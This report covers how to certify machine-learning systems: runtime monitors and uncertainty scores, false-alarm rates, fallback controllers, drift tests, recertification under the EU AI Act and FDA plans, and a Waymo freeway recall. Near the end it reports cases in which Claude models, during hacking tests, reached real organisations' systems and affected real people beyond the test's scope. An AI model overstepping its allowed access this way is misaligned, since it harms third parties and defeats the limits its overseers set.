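The disagreement is small for measurements made before release. A certifier who refuses a certificate because the detector missed 28 drones in 1,000 flights has already responded to the measurement. It is harder to decide how to respond to measurements the system makes while running, when software or a tired person may have only seconds to act.

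### From a score to an action

A monitor computes a score for each output, compares it with a threshold, and triggers a response if the score is too high. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that, for each condition, the maker state which assumption the monitor checks, which signal it uses and how often, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. The deadline is easy to overlook, but a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers a kilometre in 67 seconds, so a spotter who needs two minutes to reach the runway would be too slow.

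The score can be calculated in several ways. Predictive entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer *i*. An image that the model rates 55% drone, 40% gull and 5% aircraft has an entropy of 0.85, not far below the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. With 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy is only 0.11.

Ensemble variance measures how much the predictions of several networks differ. If five networks give drone probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.7 and the variance is 0.068. Five networks that all give 0.7 have the same average, and so the same entropy for the combined prediction, but zero variance. When the networks all give similar, uncertain predictions, this suggests that the image itself is ambiguous, perhaps because the drone is only a few grey pixels, whereas high variance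 suggests that the training data contained too few images of that kind, which the maker can fix.

Out-of-distribution scores measure how far an input differs from the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used a simple version. Their software calculates four properties of each image, such as its brightness and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. This catches a fogged lens, but a model doesn't necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong, and models also fail on familiar ones.

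All these scores share a weakness. Doak and Darling point out in *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions* that most uncertainty methods also learn from data, so they can have the same knowledge gaps as the model they are supposed to check.

### Choosing when to abstain

In selective prediction, the model gives no answer when its uncertainty is above a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. The detector that was wrong on 50 of 1,000 test images gives three points on such a curve:

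| Threshold | Images for staff to check | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 5.0% |
| High | 70 | 93.0% | 2.2% |
| Low | 345 | 65.5% | 0.8% |

The airport would normally choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage at an acceptable risk. It should then test that threshold on fresh images, because a threshold chosen for its results on one sample will usually do worse on the next. The sample must also be large enough to make a lucky result unlikely. With the low threshold, the detector made 5 errors in 655 answers, but a detector with a true error rate of 1% would do at least as well 36% of the time.

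A perfect score would put all 50 errors at the top of the ranking, so the detector could answer for the other 95% of the images without a mistake. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces the gap between a real curve and the ideal one to five sources of error. The analysis explains why better calibration is often not enough to close the gap, which requires a better ranking. If an engineer lowers every confidence value by the same rule, the values may match the error rates better, but the same images would still be checked first.

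Rabanser's method compares the predictions that a single network made at different stages of its training. It is among the best methods for selective prediction and does not require training several networks. Many other methods worsened when the training included noise to protect people's privacy, so a maker who improves one trustworthiness characteristic may have to recheck the monitor for another.

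How much a model can leave unanswered depends on the task. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 2% on ImageNet photographs, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the model's top five guesses. To achieve this, the model answered just under 60% of the photographs. That might be enough for sorting a picture archive, but an airport cannot leave 40% of the sky unexamined, so it would need people or radar to cover the rest.

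Abstention also gives a dishonest operator a way to refuse service. Rabanser shows that an operator can make a model artificially uncertain about chosen cases while keeping its accuracy high, so a bank could turn away certain applicants and blame the model's uncertainty. An auditor can detect this by checking calibration, because on those cases the model will be right far more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser combines this check with cryptographic proof that the bank ran the model it claimed to run.

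### Why a better model gives worse alarms

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong outputs and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 15% of its 585 alarms are real. Of the 9,415 outputs that pass, 10 are wrong, which lowers the error rate among accepted outputs from 1% to about 0.1%.

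The same monitor does differently with a better or a worse model.

| Model's error rate | Alarms per 10,000 outputs | Share that are real | Errors among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 925 | 49% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 2% | 0.01% |

As the model improves, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all its outputs were already correct, but there are fewer errors left to find. The alarms can therefore become less believable even when the maker releases a better detector.

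The error rate among accepted outputs also excludes mistakes made in handling the 585 alarms. If the staff overlook half of the 90 flagged errors and wrongly overrule 10 correct outputs, the whole system makes 10 + 45 + 10 = 65 errors, a rate of 0.65%. That is about six times the rate among accepted outputs, which is the figure a maker would prefer to advertise.

### Monitors on a runway detector

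Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a task close to the airport's, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images, partly because the test required a close match between the predicted and true positions.

They then added three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended range, one checks the four image properties, and one looks for unusual values inside the network. Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, which left undetected errors on 10.5% of all images. But they also wrongly rejected 31.1% of the images, and Dario and colleagues concluded that availability was still too low for safety-critical use.

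The result looks even weaker from the pilot's side. Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, so the undetected errors, which made up 10.5% of all images, were among the 59.2% that the system accepted. The error rate among accepted images was therefore 17.7%, compared with 20.2% with no monitor. The internal monitor alone achieved 18.1% while rejecting only 10.6% of the images. Adding the other two monitors therefore made accepted answers only slightly more reliable, while raising the rejection rate from 10.6% to 40.8%.

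The researchers also corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. With medium noise, the detector failed on 60.0% of the images, and the internal monitor missed nearly all of these failures, leaving errors on 56.3% of the images. The monitor of image properties caught every failure, but only because it rejected every image. With medium frosted blur, the detector failed on 38.6% of the images, and the two monitors together missed 71% of those failures.

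The experiment used deliberately simple monitors, and better ones exist. But it shows that testing a monitor only in normal conditions can mislead a certifier. The internal monitor was the most efficient of the three on ordinary images but close to useless on noisy ones, where the airport would need it most.

### People who have to answer the alarms

Many designs send uncertain cases to a person, so their safety depends on what people do after hundreds of false alarms. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms of known reliability. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If the control tower's staff did the same when 15% of alarms were real, and could not tell real alarms from false ones, they would respond to about 14 of the 90 real alarms.

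Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital for 210 hours and reviewed their patients' monitor alarms. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms needed no action, and on the ordinary ward 99% needed none. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busy shifts may explain part of the delay, but the pattern fits the laboratory results.

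People can also trust a machine too much. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. An airport could reduce this effect by having the spotter judge an uncertain image before seeing the detector's answer.

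Human review sometimes helps. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. The airport should therefore send images to spotters only in conditions where the spotters beat the detector.

### Handing control to something simpler

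People sometimes cannot respond at all. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a steep turn, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Recorded warnings and an instructor's shouts over the radio had no effect. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism overrides an untrusted controller, human or machine, that is about to do something unsafe.

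The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A decision module checks each command and hands control to a simple, verified controller if necessary. The module has to do this while the machine is still in a *recoverable* state, meaning one from which the simple controller can prevent an accident. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs 75 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from a wall, no controller can prevent a crash.

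The switch therefore needs a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate one, by shrinking the recoverable region by the maximum distance the machine can move towards danger between two checks. If the module checks the car ten times a second and the speed is constant, the margin is 3 metres, so the brakes must take over at 78 metres. A much larger margin would also be safe, but it would make the car brake repeatedly for walls it would not have hit.

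Runtime assurance has a large advantage for certification. Hobbs and colleagues note that a more complex main controller does not make the safety mechanism harder to verify, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the controller. A maker could therefore replace its neural network every month and keep the same proof. But the proof assumes that the machine behaves as its mathematical model predicts, so worn brakes can invalidate it.

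Trust in the system then depends entirely on the switch and the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that the guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops either one removes the guarantee. The American standards organisation ASTM takes the same approach for aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) accepts runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during design. But it requires the components of the safety mechanism to meet whatever level of design assurance the safety assessment dictates, so the certifier examines less software but just as strictly.

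This is difficult to apply to a drone detector. An F-16 can measure its height and speed directly, and physics determines whether it can still pull up, but no equation determines when a model has mistaken a drone for a gull. Darling and colleagues regard extending runtime assurance to learned perception as unexplored. The airport could still verify a simple rule that puts spotters on duty whenever the video stops or becomes too dark, since software can measure both without the model. That rule would not help when the picture is clear but the detector misreads it.

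### When acting on a good alarm makes things worse

Some recent experiments compare the results when a system acts on its alarms with the results when it ignores them. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A second model, the critic, predicted whether an agent was about to fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last step or added a warning. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic gave the step from the failing run the higher failure score about 94% of the time.

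Acting on its predictions rarely helped. On a set of questions that require several facts, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to at best 38.5%. The two others gained nothing. Undoing a step sometimes rescued a failing run, but it also led agents to abandon correct answers. The effect on the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

where *p* is the share of runs that fail without the response, *r* is the share of those that it rescues, and *d* is the share of successful runs that it ruins. The response helps only if *p* is greater than d/(r + d).

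A pilot with 50 household tasks in a simulator illustrates the rule. One agent failed 89% of the time, and the response rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate was 82%, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. The responses in this study were crude, and more careful ones might ruin fewer successes. Even so, the maker could not have predicted the 26-point collapse from the critic's accuracy alone.

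*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with simulated robot arms. The researchers saved the robot's complete state every few steps, restarted it from those states many times, and compared letting it continue with running a scripted recovery. Of 66 failed runs by one robot model, only 14 contained a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. When the recovery was also available, the number rose to 34. The value of an alarm therefore depended on what the robot could do next.

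They also calculated whether stopping and resetting the robot after each alarm would save time. One monitor caught 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, when there was little time left to save. To save time overall, it had to raise false alarms on fewer than 1.01% of the successful runs, but it raised them on 7.25%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at once, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3%. The real monitors came out ahead in 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of detection and timing, but none beat doing nothing in any of the 15 comparisons of total time. In separate tests on weakened robots that failed more often, one monitor did save time.

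These results do not apply directly to an airport, because a failed run in the simulator wastes time but hurts nobody. Given the losses assumed earlier for a missed drone and a false alarm, the tower should act on any alarm with more than about a 2% chance of being real, which includes alarms that are real 15% of the time. But that cut-off assumes the response always prevents the harm. If it does so in only one case out of ten, the cut-off rises to about 17%, and acting on those alarms is no longer worthwhile.

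Automatic responses can also succeed when they use few resources. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts unpromising agent runs early. An unnecessary restart wastes only a little computing time, and the system cut the amount of text the model had to process and generate by 14.6% to 20.4%, with false alarms on 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

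A monitor's accuracy can also be misleading because the monitor may only be recognising difficult cases. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) warns of this problem in failure predictors for coding agents, where retrying a task that is too difficult achieves nothing. Likewise, a drone monitor could earn a high score by flagging every foggy image, but airport staff can already see the fog and need to know which foggy images the detector got wrong.

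### The planned standard on uncertainty

Certifiers have no international standard for assessing uncertainty scores, but ISO and IEC are preparing one, the technical specification TS 25223. ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* (2024), the project's listing, gives its stage as 20.00, which means that the committee registered the project on 6 August 2024 but has not yet circulated a committee draft. The text builds on a German specification, DIN SPEC 92005, which IABG initiated. IABG also leads the international work and expects it to continue until early 2028.

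The IEC proposal *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* cites the need for "objectively verifiable criteria" and states that good uncertainty estimates should support better monitoring during use. The specification would define terms, describe the main approaches and set requirements for every stage of a system's life. The proposal includes no plan for a separate clause on what a system should do when uncertainty is high. Requirements for that response may come from elsewhere, since the project belongs to a joint working group on functional safety, the field that deals with backup controllers and safe shutdowns. For now, a maker could plausibly meet good requirements for uncertainty scores without testing how the system responds to high uncertainty.

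### Testing the system with and without its response

A certifier can test this dispute by measuring the same system with the response switched on and off. At the airport, two teams of controllers could watch the same 1,000 staged flights, mixed with long stretches of ordinary sky. One team would get only the detector's alerts, while the other would also get every uncertain image to check. The teams would swap roles halfway through so that a difference in skill could not determine the result.

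Suppose 20 drones get past controllers who have only the alerts. Controllers who also check uncertain images catch 12 of these, but while busy with pictures of gulls they miss 3 drones that the first group caught. Checking uncertain images, which is the response here, has then reduced the misses from 20 to 11. If the response made no real difference, a split of 12 to 3 or better would occur only about 1.8% of the time. A split of 12 to 9 would be weak evidence that the response helps, even with the same monitor and the same 12 extra drones caught.

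The certifier should also count needless halts in both arrangements. It should add a third arrangement in which the controllers check the same number of images, chosen at random. Controllers may spot some drones just because they are paying more attention to the screen, and the airport should not credit the uncertainty score for those. If checking uncertain images does no better than checking random ones, the maker's engineers and the auditor can keep using the score, but the airport should remove it from the controllers' screens.

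## How long does a certificate stay valid?

Within six months of a drone detector passing its tests, its maker may have released two new versions, and hobbyists may be flying a drone that wasn't on sale when the detector was tested. Certifiers disagree about whether a certificate should cover only the version they tested or later versions too.

Schweighofer and colleagues take the strict statistical view that a test result holds only for the exact parameters tested, so it cannot carry over to an updated model. A certificate for a fixed version is also easy to check. The certifier can print a short code computed from the model's file, and the airport can compute the code from its own copy and compare the two. But to keep such a certificate, the airport has to refuse updates, including those that repair faults.

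*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) calls instead for certification processes flexible enough to monitor systems that keep learning after release. The airport would then get improvements without losing its certificate, but it would have to trust the maker's update procedure, since the certifier may never have tested the version monitoring the runway.

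### What makes a certificate out of date

Distribution shift can invalidate a certificate even if nobody changes the system. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of inspection models that fail after a factory changes its machine settings. Performance may drop even after a careful attempt to reproduce the original conditions. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet by the original procedure, and existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them.

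Retraining is the usual remedy for a shift, but it can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses earlier skills as it learns from new data. For example, a detector retrained on foam gliders could lose its ability to find ordinary drones in fog. Schweighofer's group therefore treats measures against forgetting as a prerequisite for any update.

A certificate can also lapse because somebody uses the same model for another purpose, such as moving a festival's detector to an airport, or changes a component around it, such as the camera. Retraining, a new use and a new component are all deliberate changes, so the maker or operator can record them and notify the certifier. Distribution shift can happen without anyone deciding to change anything, so somebody has to check for it.

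### Looking for drift

At release, the maker stores a baseline for detecting later shifts: a sample of the images, the detector's outputs and the results of the certification test. The sample should cover a full year if possible, because normal seasonal differences will look like a shift if December images are compared with a baseline from July.

The maker can then regularly compare new images with the baseline. For a single property such as brightness, a common method is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

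D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of old and new images with a brightness of at most *x*. With 1,000 images in each sample, a gap above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. Comparing averages would be simpler but less reliable, since a mix of very dark and very bright images can have the same average as a set of grey ones.

A photograph has too many pixel values to test one by one, so Schweighofer and colleagues first use a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers. They then test each number separately with a Bonferroni correction, which for 32 numbers raises the gap needed for significance from 0.061 to about 0.085. Alternatively, they calculate one overall distance between the two sets of images, shuffle the images between the sets many times, and check how often a random split gives a distance at least as large.

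A statistically significant shift can be harmless. With 100,000 images in each sample, even a gap of 0.007 is significant, and the detector may still perform well. A daily test at the 5% level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year. Schweighofer and colleagues would therefore check the model on fresh images with known answers after an alarm, and classify the shift as benign if performance has not dropped.

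Tests on inputs can also miss a harmful change, because the right answers can change while the inputs look normal. In a recession, for example, a bank may receive the same kinds of loan application as before while more of the borrowers default.

Tests on outputs are easy to run but hard to interpret. If a detector that usually raises six alerts a week raises 15, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause could be more drones, more gulls or a dirty lens.

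Only true outcomes can confirm whether performance has fallen, and they often arrive late. The bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The airport can use its quarterly check flights, which serve as a safety performance indicator. The limit is fewer than ten misses in 250 flights. If the detector's miss rate rises to 4%, the chance of a breach in any one quarter is about 54%, and the chance that half a year passes without one is about one in five.

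The maker and the certifier should agree before release on what triggers a retest, because a maker who later gets a bad result has an incentive to call it harmless. A rule for the airport might require a retest after two weeks in a row of input alarms, after ten misses in a quarter, for every new version, and in any case after 12 months. They should also agree on what the airport will do while it waits for the result, such as posting spotters.

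### When every new version takes the test again

Retesting each version gives a system more chances to pass by luck, as does testing several requirements at once. A system exactly at the limit that takes ten independent tests at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

This matters most for borderline systems. A detector with a true miss rate of 3% has about a 0.1% chance of passing the 1,000-flight test for a 2% limit even once in ten attempts.

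Schweighofer and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, *fixed sequence testing*, the certifier tests versions in order of release, each at the full 5% level, and stops permanently at the first failure. The first inadequate version in the sequence has at most a 5% chance of passing. If it fails, the certifier tests no later versions, so the chance of ever approving an inadequate version is at most 5%.

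Under this rule, makers of good detectors can fail the test by chance. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes the 1,000-flight test 79% of the time, so five equally good versions would all pass only 31% of the time. With 10,000 flights per test, all five would almost certainly pass.

The *fallback procedure* lets testing continue after a failure. The certifier divides the 5% among the planned versions in advance, for example 1% each for five versions. If a version passes, the certifier adds its level to the next version's, but if it fails, that level is lost.

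| Version | Level if all earlier versions passed | Misses allowed in 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9 |
| 2 | 2% | 10 |
| 3 | 3% | 11 |
| 4 | 4% | 12 |
| 5 | 5% | 12 |

If version 3 fails, version 4 starts again at 1% and is allowed to miss only nine drones. The drawback is that the first test is so strict that a detector with a 1% miss rate would pass it only 46% of the time.

Neither method suits a product that receives updates indefinitely. Under fixed sequence testing, even a series of good versions will eventually include one that fails by chance, which ends testing permanently. The fallback procedure divides a total risk of 5% among the planned versions, so each version's share shrinks as the certifier plans for more. A certifier could run longer tests, or it could accept a 5% risk for each version and rely on monitoring to catch the inadequate ones that get through. Either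 choice is defensible if the certificate states whether the 5% applies to each version or to all of them together.

No correction works if the certifier doesn't know about earlier attempts. A maker could fail at one laboratory and go quietly to another, so the scheme owner should keep a register of every test, including the failures.

### The AI Act's rules on change

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. prEN 18229-1, the draft European standard on logging, repeats this definition with slight changes.

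For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented in that first assessment. A maker could plan to retrain its detector every quarter on newly sold drones. If the plan requires a miss rate below 2% and a new version misses 5% of drones, the exemption should not apply.

Whether an update affects compliance depends largely on the limit the provider chose. If its own documents allow a miss rate of 10%, an update that raises the rate from 2% to 8% does not obviously affect compliance. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, so it also judges first whether a change is substantial. If a notified body (the EU's term for an authorised outside assessor) has certified the system's technical documentation, the provider must report any planned change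 that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough.

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses, and at most five for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment, or restrict, suspend or withdraw it before it expires. A provider that declares its own conformity receives no certificate, so no expiry date applies.

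A trained model can become unreliable long before a four-year certificate expires. If a detector's miss rate starts at 1.2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, it reaches a 2% limit after eight months, with more than three years left on the certificate. Most of the protection therefore has to come from monitoring, and the expiry date can serve only as a backstop.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, which EN 18286 also addresses. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

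The amendments left Article 44 and the rule on substantial modification unchanged, but they strengthened the assessment of AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. That assessment must now cover the provider's quality management system, and periodic audits must follow it.

The draft logging standard could make these rules easier to enforce. It requires a system to record events that help identify a possible substantial modification. It also defines traceability partly as the ability to check from the logs that the system still matches the version placed on the market. This check would expose a maker that swapped the model without telling anyone. The logs would show a shift in the drones or the weather only if the maker chose to record the relevant data.

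### Plans for change in American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone further in letting makers get changes approved in advance. Normally, the maker of an authorised device needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and changes that follow the authorised plan need no new submission.

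The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update. For a drone detector, the plan might allow retraining for new drones but not for a new type of camera, and require each version to pass a fresh test before release.

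This is a good compromise if the protocol contains a real pass mark and accounts for repeated attempts. Otherwise, the regulator has approved a process for producing versions without knowing how good they will be. The plans are also new and don't have much of a track record. By mid-2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and only a small minority had such a plan.

| | EU AI Act | FDA | TÜV AUSTRIA |
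|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for a new assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | In general, any change to the certified model |
| What the maker can arrange in advance | Changes documented in the first assessment | Changes in an authorised plan | A sequence of retests with a shared error limit |
| Expiry | Four or five years for certificates, none for declarations | None for most devices | Yearly review |

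TÜV AUSTRIA has the strictest written rules, but Schweighofer and colleagues describe their methods for monitoring and retraining as ongoing research. They also leave open how to preserve certified qualities when a customer adapts the model.

Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined the public documents for 692 AI devices authorised in the United States and found that only 9% included a prospective study for monitoring after release. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 950 such devices with recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

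The early recalls are a reason to schedule the first check within months. They are weaker evidence of how quickly models decay, because many of the devices had not been on the market long enough for a late recall. A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway service had faults that appeared only in operation, after approval. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had given the company a permit for driverless rides, and Waymo had judged its cars ready for freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, records the first faults. On six occasions in April 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had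 changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction near San Francisco.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow down near them. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June.

The fix did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None of these entries caused a collision or an injury. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

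On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

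Waymo also filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem with software before it filed that recall. For the closed lanes, its only remedy by the end of November was to keep the cars off freeways.

Waymo's published crash analysis could not have revealed this fault, because it covers only surface streets and these events caused no crashes. The events also came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so a fleet's miles are not independent trials, just as 20 frames from one test flight are not.

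The episode doesn't fully support either side. Tying the certificate to the April version would have kept the original fault in place, but the June update shows that a maker can install a fix across its fleet without curing the problem. Regulators can also narrow the domain an approval covers, rather than keep it unchanged or withdraw it. The DMV, for example, left Waymo free to drive on city streets. According to NHTSA, Waymo had done something similar in an earlier recall, when it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while working on a remedy.

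The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Showing this by driving alone could take a long time. Eleven events in 40 days is about 0.28 a day. To be 95% confident that a new fix had cut this rate by 90%, Waymo would need about 109 days without an event at the same volume of freeway driving, and even that would be too short because the events come in groups. Waymo could get evidence sooner by staging closures on a test track, with cones and signs in the arrangements its cars failed to handle.

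### Do audit tools cover the whole lifecycle?

Auditors have fewer ways to check a system after release than before it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten governance instruments, including laws, standards, labels and benchmarks. They rated only three as strong on lifecycle coverage (NIST's framework, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and ISO/IEC 42001) and the other seven as partial.

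The ratings probably make the current situation look better than it is, because they are based on what an instrument's documents require, not on what anybody does. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves found that instruments treat monitoring after release inconsistently and that verification of it is almost absent. They argue for a new certification scheme, so they have an interest in finding gaps.

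They also cite a 2025 study by Victor Ojewale and colleagues, who examined 435 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. Many of the tools helped people evaluate systems or set standards, but did not provide what is needed to turn audit findings into accountability. For the airport, a tool that plots the miss rate each month is of limited use if no one has the authority to suspend the certificate when the rate exceeds 2%.

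### Publishing failure rates after certification

Certifiers could settle much of this dispute by publishing how many of their certified systems still meet the limit after 6, 12 and 24 months. The record would have to include systems that their makers had withdrawn, since the worst ones are likely to be withdrawn first. It would also need to list every version, every failed attempt and the date of every update.

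An aviation authority could run an experiment with 200 airports that use certified detectors. Half, chosen at random, would keep the certified version for two years, with changes only for urgent faults. The other half would accept quarterly updates under a plan fixed in advance. Independent testers would run the same long series of test flights at every airport each year.

If 5 of the 100 fixed detectors and 20 of the 100 updated ones exceeded the limit after a year, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the authority should require a full retest of each version. The reverse result would favour certificates that remain valid when the system is updated. The same data would help the authority decide how long certificates should last. If few of the fixed detectors had failed after one year but a third had failed after two, the authority should issue one-year certificates.

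## Can general-purpose models and agents be certified this way?

Estimating a failure rate requires a defined population of cases. A drone detector does one job, so a tester can describe the conditions it will operate in and draw test flights from them. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no single application domain. People may use the same model to translate a lease, check a drug dose and write software, and they will later use it for something its maker never considered, so nobody can say what the population of cases is.

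Agents add another difficulty because they work in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or an email account. Suppose the airport has an agent handle the paperwork after each drone alert. The agent takes 20 steps to look up the delayed flights, check the weather record, write a report and send it to the police and the airlines. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes only 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the reports without a mistake. To keep the failure rate for whole reports below 2%, it would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

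Real errors are not independent. An agent that looks up the wrong runway in step 2 will get most of the later steps wrong too, while one that rereads its work may catch that mistake at step 15. The tester therefore has to run whole tasks.

The result also depends on the tools the model can use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In a properly sealed test, the same models could not have reached those systems.

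Even with fixed tools, an agent may fail in some runs and not in others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate was probably between 11% and 35%. A tester who ran the task only three times would have had about a 50% chance of seeing no such behaviour. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the rate does not apply to those releases.

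### Tests that stop measuring

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was long a standard measure of how well models write software. Each problem gives the model a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI created the set but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

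Software engineers audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. Some of the hidden tests required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If the other 418 problems in the set are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the set had little room left to distinguish stronger models.

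The problems had also leaked into training data. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. A model trained on the repair can supply the unmentioned function name, so its score partly measures exposure to the test. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks, which fits the rule that certifiers need fresh cases. However, outsiders then have to trust whoever keeps the tasks.

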